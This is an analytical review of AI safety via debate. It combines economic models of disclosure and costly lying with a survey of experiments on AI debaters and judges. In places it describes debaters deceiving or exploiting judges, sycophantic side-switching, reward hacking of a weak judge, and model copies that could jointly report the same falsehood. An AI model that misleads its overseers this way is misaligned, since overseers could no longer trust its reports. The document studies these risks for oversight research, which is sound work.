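*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers speakers who can withhold facts but cannot forge them. Suppose Alice and Bob both hold the complete test record, which shows that the probability of failure is θ. Alice wants the judge's estimate to be as low as possible, and Bob wants it to be as high as possible. If the judge were about to settle on an estimate above θ, Alice would gain by showing the record, and if the estimate were below θ, Bob would. The judge reaches the right answer even after drawing foolish conclusions from silence, because any mistake gives one debater a reason to correct it.

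A judge who hears only Bob has to be more suspicious. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If Bob never showed anything, the judge would estimate 0.5, so Bob gains by showing a record of 0.6 or 0.8. Silence then means 0.2 or 0.4, and the judge estimates 0.3, so Bob shows a record of 0.4 too. Bob then stays silent only at 0.2, so the judge can infer 0.2 from his silence. Economists call this unravelling.

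People follow this logic only partly. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) describes two experiments on it. Jin and colleagues found that a lone speaker who could stay silent but not lie withheld some information. Sheth found that competition between speakers brought out significantly more information and left listeners better off, though some information still stayed hidden.

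### When a fact stays hidden

When debaters share a bias, there may be a fact that neither wants to show. Suppose θ is 0.30, Alice wants the judge to answer 0.36 and Bob wants 0.44. If the judge is about to answer 0.36, a log that would lower the estimate to 0.30 hurts them both. A suspicious judge who knows that both want high estimates, and that both have the log, can still work out why it is missing, but a trusting judge can't. If the debaters were opposed, the judge would not need this suspicion.

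Suspicion of silence also fails to make a debater disclose everything if he may have no evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on a model of this problem by Dye (1985). Let θ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose Bob, who wants the highest possible estimate, has the record with probability 3/4. He shows any θ above the judge's estimate after silence. In equilibrium that estimate is 1/3, the average over two cases that are equally likely when Bob is silent. In the first, he has no record and θ averages 1/2. In the second, he is hiding a θ below 1/3, which averages 1/6.

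The information loss is about 0.016. It would be 0.063 if Bob could only talk, because nobody would believe a speaker who always wants a higher estimate. If p is the probability that Bob has the record, he hides any value below √(1 − p)/(1 + √(1 − p)). This cutoff falls to zero as p approaches 1, so in the limit he hides nothing and unravelling is again complete.

Now suppose Alice has the same record three times in four, independently of whether Bob has it. If both are silent, the judge answers 1/2, so Bob shows only values above 1/2 and Alice only values below it. Bob now hides values between 1/3 and 1/2 that he would have shown on his own. Silence is better for him than before because the judge considers that Alice may be hiding a high value. Kartik and colleagues prove that opposed speakers with access to the same evidence always show less than each would alone. In this example the judge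 still gains from the second debater because each shows what the other hides, and the expected squared error falls from 0.037 to 0.021.

Shin (1998) used this kind of uncertainty to argue for adversarial courts over inquisitorial ones, where the judge investigates. If Bob is more likely than Alice to have the record and neither produces it, that counts against Bob. The judge can therefore place the burden of proof on whoever could meet it more easily.

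### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

To present evidence, a debater has to find the relevant lines, explain them and use up part of a word limit. Hiding evidence can also hurt the debater, for example if an audit later reveals that they knew about a failed test. Kartik and colleagues ask how these costs change a debater's response to an opponent. In their main model, each debater may have a separate piece of evidence, and the errors in the two pieces are independent.

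If neither showing nor hiding evidence has a cost, a debater shows exactly what it would show if it were the only debater. If hiding is costly, each debater shows more when the other does. Suppose Bob wants the judge's estimate to be high and has evidence he is only just willing to hide. Hiding it is costly, so the judge's estimate after his silence must be higher than the one he privately thinks correct. He expects Alice's evidence to lower the judge's estimate towards his own, so he gains less from silence and shows more.

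If showing evidence is costly, the effect reverses. When Bob is only just willing to stay silent, his evidence is better for him than the judge assumes, but he withholds it to save the cost. He expects Alice's evidence to raise the judge's estimate somewhat anyway, so he has less reason to show his own and shows less. This holds whichever way Alice is biased, because the argument depends only on how informative she is.

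An extra debater can therefore leave the judge worse off. In one example from the paper, the judge estimates the answer to a yes-or-no question. Showing evidence costs 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the value of moving the judge from certain "no" to certain "yes". The judge's expected squared error is 0.1864 with one debater and rises to 0.19 with two opposed debaters, because each then shows only its most favourable kind of evidence. Raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium with an error of 0.1864 again. These differences are tiny, but they show that adding a second debater or lowering the cost of showing evidence does not always help the judge. In AI debate, two copies of a model usually read the same files, so the assumption that their evidence is independent often fails.

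### A judge with limited attention

Even if debaters lose nothing by showing evidence, the judge may not have time for all of it. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this problem in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* using a simple game they call feature debate.

1. Both debaters see a long list of elementary facts, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1.
2. They take turns to reveal facts, N each. The judge can verify one of them, and the model assumes that this is enough to deter false statements.
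3. The judge calculates the expected answer given the revealed facts.
4. Each debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from this estimate minus its own.

If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate reaches the correct result, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 relevant facts, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Suppose a change is safe only if it passes three checks, and the judge thinks it has an even chance of passing each one. It has in fact passed all three, but each debater may reveal only two facts. Alice reveals two passes, and Bob reveals two irrelevant facts. Both have played their best strategies, yet the judge's estimate that the change is safe is 1/2 when it should be 1. If the judge had thought each check had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the estimate would be 0.1. With three facts each, Alice could reveal all three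 passes and win.

This failure depends on Kovařík and Carey's assumption that the judge is naive and treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. A judge who reasons as in the unravelling argument would notice that Bob had time to reveal a failed check and did not. If Bob knows all the results, his silence proves that the third check passed. If he would overlook a failure one time in five, the judge's probability that the check passed rises from 1/2 to 5/6.

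Other questions are hard because the judge needs every fact to answer them. If several configuration files can each flip a setting, the naive estimate of whether the setting ends up on stays at 1/2 until the judge has seen every file. A debater can also stall. Suppose Bob reveals that the change removes a safety check. The judge's estimate drops sharply, and Alice has to spend a turn showing that another module performs the same check. If each of Bob's objections takes several facts to answer, Alice runs out of turns.

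The best case is independent evidence, where each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Each debater then reveals its strongest facts, and the judge's error depends on the facts they leave out. Suppose every fact doubles the odds for one side, and Alice has 15 such facts while Bob has 5. If each may reveal only five, a naive judge ends at even odds, though the full record favours Alice by about 1,000 to 1. Heckett and Conitzer's politician overcame this imbalance by announcing a list of preferred evidence in advance.

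Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order of the speakers as a practical test for such failures. If the swap changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### When a lie costs more the larger it is

Many claims fall between a bare assertion and a log that nobody can forge. A debater may be able to misstate a result, but only by inventing supporting detail, risking a penalty or overcoming a trained reluctance to lie. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses two opposed speakers who lose more by making larger misstatements.

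Let z be the safety margin of the change, positive if it is safe and negative if it is unsafe. Alice and Bob both know z, and each privately reports a number to the judge, who approves or rejects the change. In the simplest case, Alice gains 1 from approval, Bob gains 1 from rejection, and a debater who reports r loses |r − z|. Neither debater benefits from misstating z by more than 1, because the penalty would be larger than the gain from a favorable verdict.

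Babbling is impossible in this game. If the judge ignored a debater, that debater would save money by telling the truth, and the judge should then listen. But the debaters can't always tell the truth. Suppose they did, and the judge then heard 0.2 from Alice and −0.2 from Bob. If the judge approves after hearing these reports, Alice gains by lying when z is −0.2. If the judge rejects, Bob gains by lying when z is 0.2.

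In some equilibria the judge always decides correctly, but these depend on the judge holding strange beliefs. In one of them, Bob tells the truth, Alice reports exactly 1 whenever z is between 0 and 1, and the judge approves only if she reports at least 1. Her report is reliable because it would cost her more than 1 if the change were unsafe. Suppose z is 0.4 and Alice avoids the cost of exaggerating by reporting 0.4, as Bob does. To keep Alice exaggerating, the judge has to reject the change, even though both debaters report that it is safe and Bob wants it rejected. Rejecting it would make sense only if the judge believed that Bob had incurred a cost to lie against his own interest.

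Vaccari proves that every equilibrium with a perfectly accurate judge has a flaw of this kind. Such an equilibrium fails if the judge attributes an unexpected pair of reports to one speaker whenever possible, or if there is a small chance of misreading a report. One exception is when a debater loses nothing by staying silent. Bob then says nothing, the judge can ignore him, and no second report exposes Alice when she economises. If Bob loses anything by staying silent, he prefers to tell the truth, and the problem returns.

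### What the judge learns from costly lies

Vaccari then requires the judge to respond sensibly. When the reports conflict, a higher one must make approval more attractive, and the judge must rule out lies that could never have left the debater better off. Essentially one equilibrium remains, and in it the debaters randomise. If Alice always told the truth about a slightly safe change, Bob would lie just enough to win. She would exaggerate to block him, he would lie more, and so on until Bob would lose more by lying than he would gain by winning. He would then tell the truth, and Alice would no longer need to exaggerate.

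In the symmetric case, the judge follows whichever report is further from zero. If |z| is at least 1/2, both debaters tell the truth. If |z| is smaller, each debater tells the truth with probability 2|z|, and the verdict is right with probability (1 + 4z²)/2.

| Distance of z from zero | Each debater tells the truth | Verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 82% |
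| 0.50 or more | 100% | 100% |

The judge does badly on close cases and well on clear ones. If z is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the verdict is right five times in six, and the information loss is 1/3. The much tighter limit for debaters with small role terms doesn't apply, because the penalty for lying here can be as large as the value of the verdict.

If each further step away from the truth costs more than the last, debaters who lie tend to tell large lies, because each debater's behaviour has to keep the other indifferent between lies of different sizes. Vaccari relates the model to Shin's conjecture that the case for adversarial courts depends on evidence that nobody can forge.

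Albertazzi and colleagues tested the game online with 192 students from the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds, two speakers saw a number between −100 and 100, and a third student guessed whether it was positive or negative. One speaker earned more if the guess was "positive" and the other if it was "negative", and both paid in proportion to the size of their lies. In half the sessions, only one speaker could report.

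Guessers were right 72.2 per cent of the time with one speaker and 74.0 per cent with two. The second speaker did not significantly increase guessers' earnings, while total spending on lies doubled. Guessers were right 95 per cent of the time when the two reports had the same sign, but only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when the reports conflicted.

In theory the guessers should have followed the sign of the average report, but the published figures imply that this rule would have been right only about 71 per cent of the time. The speakers lied less than the partly revealing equilibrium predicts. When the truth was against them, they reported the wrong sign in 41 to 46 per cent of cases instead of the predicted 60, and guessers beat the predicted accuracy of 62 per cent. The study suggests that real speakers are more honest than the theory assumes, but that a judge may gain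 little from hearing a second speaker at the same time. The researchers had planned a version where the speakers took turns, but ran out of money.

### How the first report can set the burden of proof

Taking turns makes a large difference in theory. *Efficient communication in organizations* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that two opposed speakers who report once each, in public and in sequence, can lead the judge to the right decision without either of them lying. Vaccari calls this arrangement public advocacy.

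Suppose Bob speaks first. If he says the change is safe, the judge approves it, since Bob would gain from a rejection. If he reports a negative margin r, the judge approves only if Alice reports at least r + 1 or 0, whichever is higher. For example, if Bob reports −0.3, Alice has to report at least 0.7 for the judge to approve.

- If Bob is telling the truth, reporting 0.7 would cost Alice 1, which is all she could gain. She has no reason to lie.
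- If z is really 0.1, reporting 0.7 costs her only 0.6. She does so and wins, and Bob has paid for a lie that achieved nothing.

Bob therefore tells the truth, and so does Alice. The judge's reaction to a disagreement is also reasonable, because Alice would make such a costly claim only if Bob had lied.

Vaccari proves that no equally simple arrangement is both accurate and free of wasteful lying if the speakers can agree on a plan beforehand. Two speakers who both want approval can agree to report the same false number, and neither will break the agreement, because the judge would distrust conflicting reports. Copies of a model that share a bias might report the same false number without any discussion.

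The scheme fails if lying costs nothing, because a liar would then be willing to make any report. The judge must also know roughly how much a lie costs Alice. After Bob reports −0.3, any burden between 0.7 and 1 works. A burden of 0.85 still works if the judge is slightly wrong about her cost, as long as a lie of size 1 costs her between about 0.87 and 1.18. If it costs her only 0.5, she can overturn a true report, and if it costs her 2, correcting a false one isn't worthwhile for her. The range of safe burdens is narrower when the case is closer.

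### Self-persuasion and honesty training

Role-induced biases change the cost of lying. Honesty training raises it only for a debater on the false side, while self-persuasion removes it. Vaccari doesn't study these biases, but his formulas give an idea of how much each matters.

Let z again be equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If each debater's penalty for a lie is |r − z|, one verdict in six is wrong. If honesty training makes the penalty five times as large for both, only one verdict in 30 is wrong. If Alice can't lie and the judge knows it, the judge can follow her report and always be right.

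Alice's honesty may make the judge do worse if the judge doesn't know about it. Suppose Alice always tells the truth, while the judge still follows the more extreme report. Whenever z is between 0 and 1/2, it is worth it for Bob to report a negative number slightly larger in size than Alice's number, so one verdict in four is wrong. Honesty training therefore helps most when both debaters have it or when the judge knows which one does.

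Self-persuasion weakens the burden of proof. Suppose z is −0.3, Bob says so, and Alice has come to believe it is −0.2. She now expects to lose 0.9 instead of 1 by reporting 0.7, so she makes that report, and the judge approves an unsafe change. A fine for lying has the same weakness, because she underestimates how much she will pay. Raising the burden to 1 solves this as long as she still believes the change is unsafe. If she has convinced herself it is safe, she will meet any burden an honest defender of a barely safe change could meet.

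Evidence that nobody can forge protects better against this bias. A debater who underrates unwelcome evidence, as the students in Engel and Glöckner's mock court did, might see no reason to mention a failed test. Her opponent still has a strong reason to show it, and the judge can read the test log regardless of what either debater believes. Overconfidence might even help the judge if it leads a debater to reveal a fact that she wrongly expects to support her case.

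For claims that the judge can't check, honesty training is more useful than self-persuasion, but its value depends on how much the role distorts the debater's beliefs. If the judge relies on Alice because she can't lie, but her role makes her read every safety margin 0.1 too high, she sincerely calls some unsafe changes safe and 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong. If she reads the margins 0.3 too high, 15 per cent are wrong, almost as many as when both debaters lie at the ordinary cost.

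## Experiments with AI debaters and judges

Most experiments on AI debate assign each debater a side, so their results include any bias that comes from the role. But few of them measure that bias. They measure how often the judge is right, which also depends on the debaters' skill and the judge's own biases.

### Early results with assigned sides

The usual task is a reading test in which the debaters have read a short science-fiction story and the judge hasn't. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story and the other defends a wrong one. Both can show the judge quotations that software has checked against the text.

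In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, acted as debaters and judges. Judges were right more often in debates than in consultancies, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 made the arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one that seemed most persuasive. Without help, the study's AI judges were right 48 per cent of the time and its human judges 60 per cent.

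*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

The AI debaters in these studies only followed prompts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small model to win debates against copies of itself, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to win had no clear effect on accuracy.

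The table shows results from the reading test. Information loss here is twice the error rate because the two answers are equally likely to be correct.

| Experiment | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | Information loss in debate | Information loss in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters and judges | 84% | 74% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
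| The same study, GPT-4 debaters and human judges | 78% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 88% | 78% | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| The same study, AI debaters and judges | 76% | 54% | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Arnesen and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 77% | 68% | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The loss of 0.92 is close to the total loss that the cheap-talk model predicts for a consultant with an assigned answer, but part of it may come from the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo sided with their consultant 72 per cent of the time before they trained either the judge or the consultant. A judge that always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time, so they retrained their judge to correct this tendency.

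Kenton and colleagues also report results for debaters that choose their own answer, but no debater in the study made a choice. The researchers took debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. They did the same for consultancies. Judges believed consultants about as readily when this answer was wrong as when it was right, and they caught wrong answers much more often in debates. These results show how often judges accept a model's mistakes, but not whether a debater that chooses its side is more or less biased than one that is assigned a side.

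### Weak arguments for wrong answers

The GPT-4 consultancies in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave an early sign that models might be reluctant to lie. Human judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may be partly responsible.

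GPT-4 may also have lacked the skill to lie well. A judge who spots a badly told lie has a strong clue that the consultant has the wrong answer, but a judge who spots none may still have doubts. Kenton and colleagues warn that honesty training may have limited their own debaters too, and suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful. If wrong answers were still harder for those models to defend, reluctance to lie would not be the main reason.

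Results from Khan and colleagues suggest that any such reluctance is easy to overcome. When they selected the most persuasive of several drafts, consultants with wrong answers gained more than consultants with right ones. In debates, however, more persuasive models had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. Checkable evidence, unlike a reluctance to lie, explains why an opponent makes this difference. The opponent can quote the passage that a lone consultant leaves out.

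Researchers still expect honesty training to affect what debaters say. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to stay consistent with a general position, such as the false claim that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The researchers feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. The rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct, but it also hides any convergence that a reluctance to lie might cause.

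### Debaters with views of their own

Whether a debater is lying depends on what it believes, which the reading tests don't measure. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question several times and in different wordings. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which rewording didn't change any model's answer.

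A model then read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote the descriptions so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above revenge read that the judge was vindictive. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such character and was instructed to be objective. Every pair of models debated each question, sometimes writing at the same time and sometimes in turn. The models switched sides so that each argued both for and against its own view.

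All four models chose to argue against their own view far more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none. This could be sycophancy, or it could be a strategy for winning, since the prompt told the models to convince the judge and the side the judge seemed to favour would be easier to defend. An experimenter could separate these explanations by describing one judge's opinions to the debaters and having a different, neutral judge pick the winner. If the debaters were told this and still switched sides, the incentive to win would not explain the switch.

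In the debates, every model was more persuasive when it argued for its own view. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge may simply have shared the debaters' views. Regardless of who was arguing, an average of 84.5 per cent of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side when the debaters wrote at the same time, and 85.9 per cent did when they took turns. Random verdicts would have produced about 58 per cent.

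Suppose a debater's beliefs have no effect on how well it argues, the judge's preferred side wins 84.5 per cent of debates, and that side matches the debater's own view on three-quarters of questions. The debater then wins 0.75 × 0.845 + 0.25 × 0.155, or 67 per cent, of the debates in which it defends its own view, and 33 per cent of the others. Agreement between the models is plausible, since one of the dilemmas is whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Carro and colleagues say the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

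The argument ratings in Carro and colleagues' study also count against the idea that lying is harder. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a debater had written for and against its own view, without knowing which were which. It rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but that effort would then have to make the arguments better yet less persuasive. The ratings and the verdicts are easier to reconcile if the judge's own opinion decided many of the debates. However, the ratings came from a different model than the verdicts, and they may reflect GPT-5-chat's own preferences.

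Asking the judge for its opinion before the debate would help settle this. If debaters still did better when arguing for their own views on questions where the judge disagreed with them, shared opinions couldn't explain the advantage. Even then, the result would show that sincerity helps a debater, not that truth does, because the questions have no agreed answers. A debater that had persuaded itself of a false claim would have the same advantage as one that believed a true claim.

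### Judges with beliefs of their own

Other experiments study the judge's beliefs instead. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge said whether a claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The debaters had assigned sides and didn't know what the judge believed.

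*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) shares many researchers with Carro and colleagues' study. It uses 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, again with assigned positions and no information about the judge. Each of the 507 human participants judged a single exchange in one of five versions of the experiment. The researchers also tested AI judges, and sometimes included a true or false general belief about the topic in the judge's instructions.

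| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| The same study, sceptical people | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| The same study, Claude Sonnet 4 without an added belief | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
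| Claude Sonnet 4 with a true general belief | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with a false general belief | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15 points compared with 5 for sceptics, but this difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, only 40 per cent of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 61 per cent of sceptics.

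The 2026 result for people is encouraging but uncertain. The debate group's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent, which is statistically significant, while the fall in the consultancy group's accuracy is not. But the debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, so its accuracy might have risen somewhat on a second try anyway. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which are so small that the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

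AI judges varied much more. Without an added belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. With a false belief in its instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent, but GPT-5.2 fell from 17 to 6. These instructions required the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how each model resolved that conflict rather than how well it weighed the arguments.

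The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. Elasky and colleagues offer a related explanation, that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Both explanations concern what the judge and the debaters know, and neither requires the debaters to be biased.

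One test by Rahman and colleagues bears on whether debaters slant their arguments to please the judge. They gave GPT-4o judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants, and shared this information with the debaters in one of two conditions. The judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters had this information and 77.3 per cent when they didn't. Accuracy should have fallen if both debaters had harmfully slanted their arguments towards the judge's beliefs. But a model playing a sceptic still has its own knowledge of the subject, so it may be harder to mislead than a real sceptic.

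Using several judges can cancel out some of their individual errors. In the 2026 study, when groups of people voted after a debate, with confident votes given more weight, their accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent. Voting did not reliably improve the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring a consensus reduced it from 49 to 44 per cent. When the copies discussed a question, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models became more accurate through discussion. Identical judges, like debaters with shared biases, therefore tend to make the same errors and are less able to correct each other.

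### Judges swayed by how a debater argues

A debater can also exploit weaknesses in the judge's reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), the second study from October 2026, isolates this effect. Two AI debaters argued over which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: placing information early to anchor the judge, committing logical fallacies, adding jargon or writing at greater length. They made 68 debates from four stories, and 369 people each judged one.

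The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Greater length had the largest estimate, but the longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so the judges may have responded to content as well as style. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so the average effect without this selection could be smaller.

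Because the researchers told the debaters how to argue, the experiment measures the judge's bias, not a role-induced bias in the debaters. A debater that argues only to win would use jargon if it swayed the judge. If Alice always uses jargon, the judge approves more changes, both safe and unsafe, and the information loss may stay the same. But if only the debater with the wrong answer uses it, a shift of 8.6 points in the verdicts raises the information loss by about 0.17. Reluctance to lie might not prevent this, because jargon and extra length don't require any false statement.

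People who correctly identified the side with the rewritten arguments were less likely to vote for it (48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of the others). This suggests that recognising a technique helps people resist it, but people who disliked an argument for other reasons may have been more likely to call it biased.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater with the true culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could arise because the first two mysteries were easier. Other studies don't show the same pattern. Carro and colleagues' judge favoured the second speaker, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between speaking in turn and speaking at the same time.

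### Which predictions have been tested

Arnesen and colleagues came closest to testing why an opponent helps. They showed the judge speeches by two consultants side by side, so the judge read both cases but neither consultant had seen the other's. The judge was right 75 per cent of the time, almost as often as in debate. The judge was also as accurate after one-round debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two-round ones. The models in which speakers take turns rely on the threat of correction, and these debaters may have been too weak for that threat to matter.

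The opponent had a clearer effect during training. Debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants repeated themselves more and quoted less, although the decline in quoting was barely significant. Debaters' win rates with the judge from training also correlated more strongly with their win rates with a different judge (0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). These results are consistent with the prediction that competition brings out evidence the judge can check.

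*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found a similar benefit in mathematics. A model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts without an opponent soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training with a critic prevented this. But the researchers warn that, without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

No experiment has yet tested the main predictions about role-induced bias. Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' views only before the debates, so they couldn't see whether arguing for a side changed those views. The debaters' bets on their own victory show overconfidence, but not whether their views changed. None of these debates gave a debater a separate stake in the judge's conclusion. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did that in their cheap-talk game, but with a single speaker and a bias that existed only in the prompt. No experiment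 with AI debaters has therefore compared opposed biases with shared ones, or tested the claim that a small role term decides which of several equally good arguments a debater uses.

A direct test would train pairs of debaters to win and add a small reward that depends on the judge's estimate. The experimenter would vary four things separately:

- the size of this extra reward
- whether it pulls the two debaters in opposite directions or the same one
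- whether the judge can check any of their claims
- whether the judge knows about the extra reward

The questions would need known answers on a graded scale, such as the failure rates of past code changes. Each debater would privately estimate the answer before and after arguing, with a reward for accuracy, to distinguish changes in belief from changes in preference. The judge would record an estimate before the debate so that its prior opinions are not mistaken for an effect of the debaters.

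One of the predictions precise enough to be proved wrong is that a judge who can check nothing will be right at most 55 per cent of the time, if each debater's role term varies by at most 0.05 and safe and unsafe changes are equally common. About 800 debates would give an 80 per cent chance of telling 55 per cent accuracy from guessing. If the judge did much better than 55 per cent, the debaters might not yet have found their best strategies, or they might have an unmeasured reluctance to lie that outweighs the extra reward. Training the debaters further would help rule out the first explanation, and repeating the test with models that had no honesty training would help rule out the second.

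## Debate rules that reduce the loss

A developer who suspects that debaters are biased can change the rules of the debate. Support for each change comes from theory and from experiments on related problems.

### Swapping sides and averaging

The simplest remedy is to repeat the debate with the roles reversed and average the results. Suppose the true probability that the code change will fail is 0.30, and three things distort the judge's estimate:

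- The judge leans 0.06 towards the side that speaks first.
- Model X argues better than model Y, which moves the estimate 0.04 towards X's side.
- Both models overstate risks, which raises the estimate by 0.05.

| Defends the change | Attacks the change | Speaks first | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | X | 0.25 |
| X | Y | Y | 0.37 |
| Y | X | Y | 0.33 |
| Y | X | X | 0.45 |

The average is 0.35. Averaging cancels the advantages of speaking order and skill. It would also cancel a role-induced bias that is stronger in X than in Y, since that bias would favour whichever side X was on. The shared overstatement of 0.05 remains. Swapping also can't help if one position is easier to argue, for example because warnings are more persuasive than reassurances, since one of the debaters argues that position in every debate.

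For yes-or-no verdicts, judging the debate in both speaking orders is no more accurate on average than choosing one order at random. Even if speaking order caused the whole gap between 63 and 41 per cent that Liu and colleagues found, both methods would average 52 per cent. Kenton and colleagues found that judging both orders did not significantly change accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance, so they consider random order sufficient. The second debate is still useful for a single important decision, because if the verdicts conflict, the developer knows not to rely on either.

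How often verdicts conflict depends on the task. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the parties in legal cases substantially affected AI judges' rulings, beyond any steady preference for the first or second party. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where debaters decided whether documents were relevant to a search, reversing the order changed only 22 of 676 labels. But that comparison covered only cases where the debaters had reached a consensus, which were probably easier.

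If the debaters write at the same time, the developer can swap the order in which the judge reads their arguments. If they take turns, the second speaker's text answers the first's, so the developer has to run a new debate to swap the order. Carro and colleagues found that their judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. For this reason, the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* wrote simultaneously.

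### Letting debaters choose their side

A debater that chooses its own answer doesn't have to defend a claim it considers false. This removes the handicap of a debater reluctant to lie and any self-persuasion caused by being assigned a side. Free choice also lets the debaters agree, which most of the fully revealing equilibria require.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) considers an expert that chooses which answer to defend and is rewarded in training only for convincing the judge. If its best case for the correct answer is more convincing than its best case for the wrong one, the expert will choose the correct answer even if it would like to mislead the judge. If the two cases are equally convincing, it can choose the wrong answer without losing reward, so a small role term determines which answer it gives.

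Free choice can even do better than debate when the expert is unsure what the judge will find convincing. In one of Roger's examples, the correct answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the persuasiveness of each case varies a lot between questions. An expert that can't predict this variation does best by always choosing the correct answer. In a debate, the judge compares both cases and will often pick the wrong one. If the correct answer's average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation in each case's persuasiveness, the judge is right only 56 per cent of the time.

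The example assumes that seeing the two cases side by side doesn't make either more or less convincing. A commenter on Roger's post objects that the comparison is the whole point of debate. A judge who knows little mathematics might accept an argument that √3 is rational and, on another occasion, an argument that it is irrational, but could not accept both in one debate.

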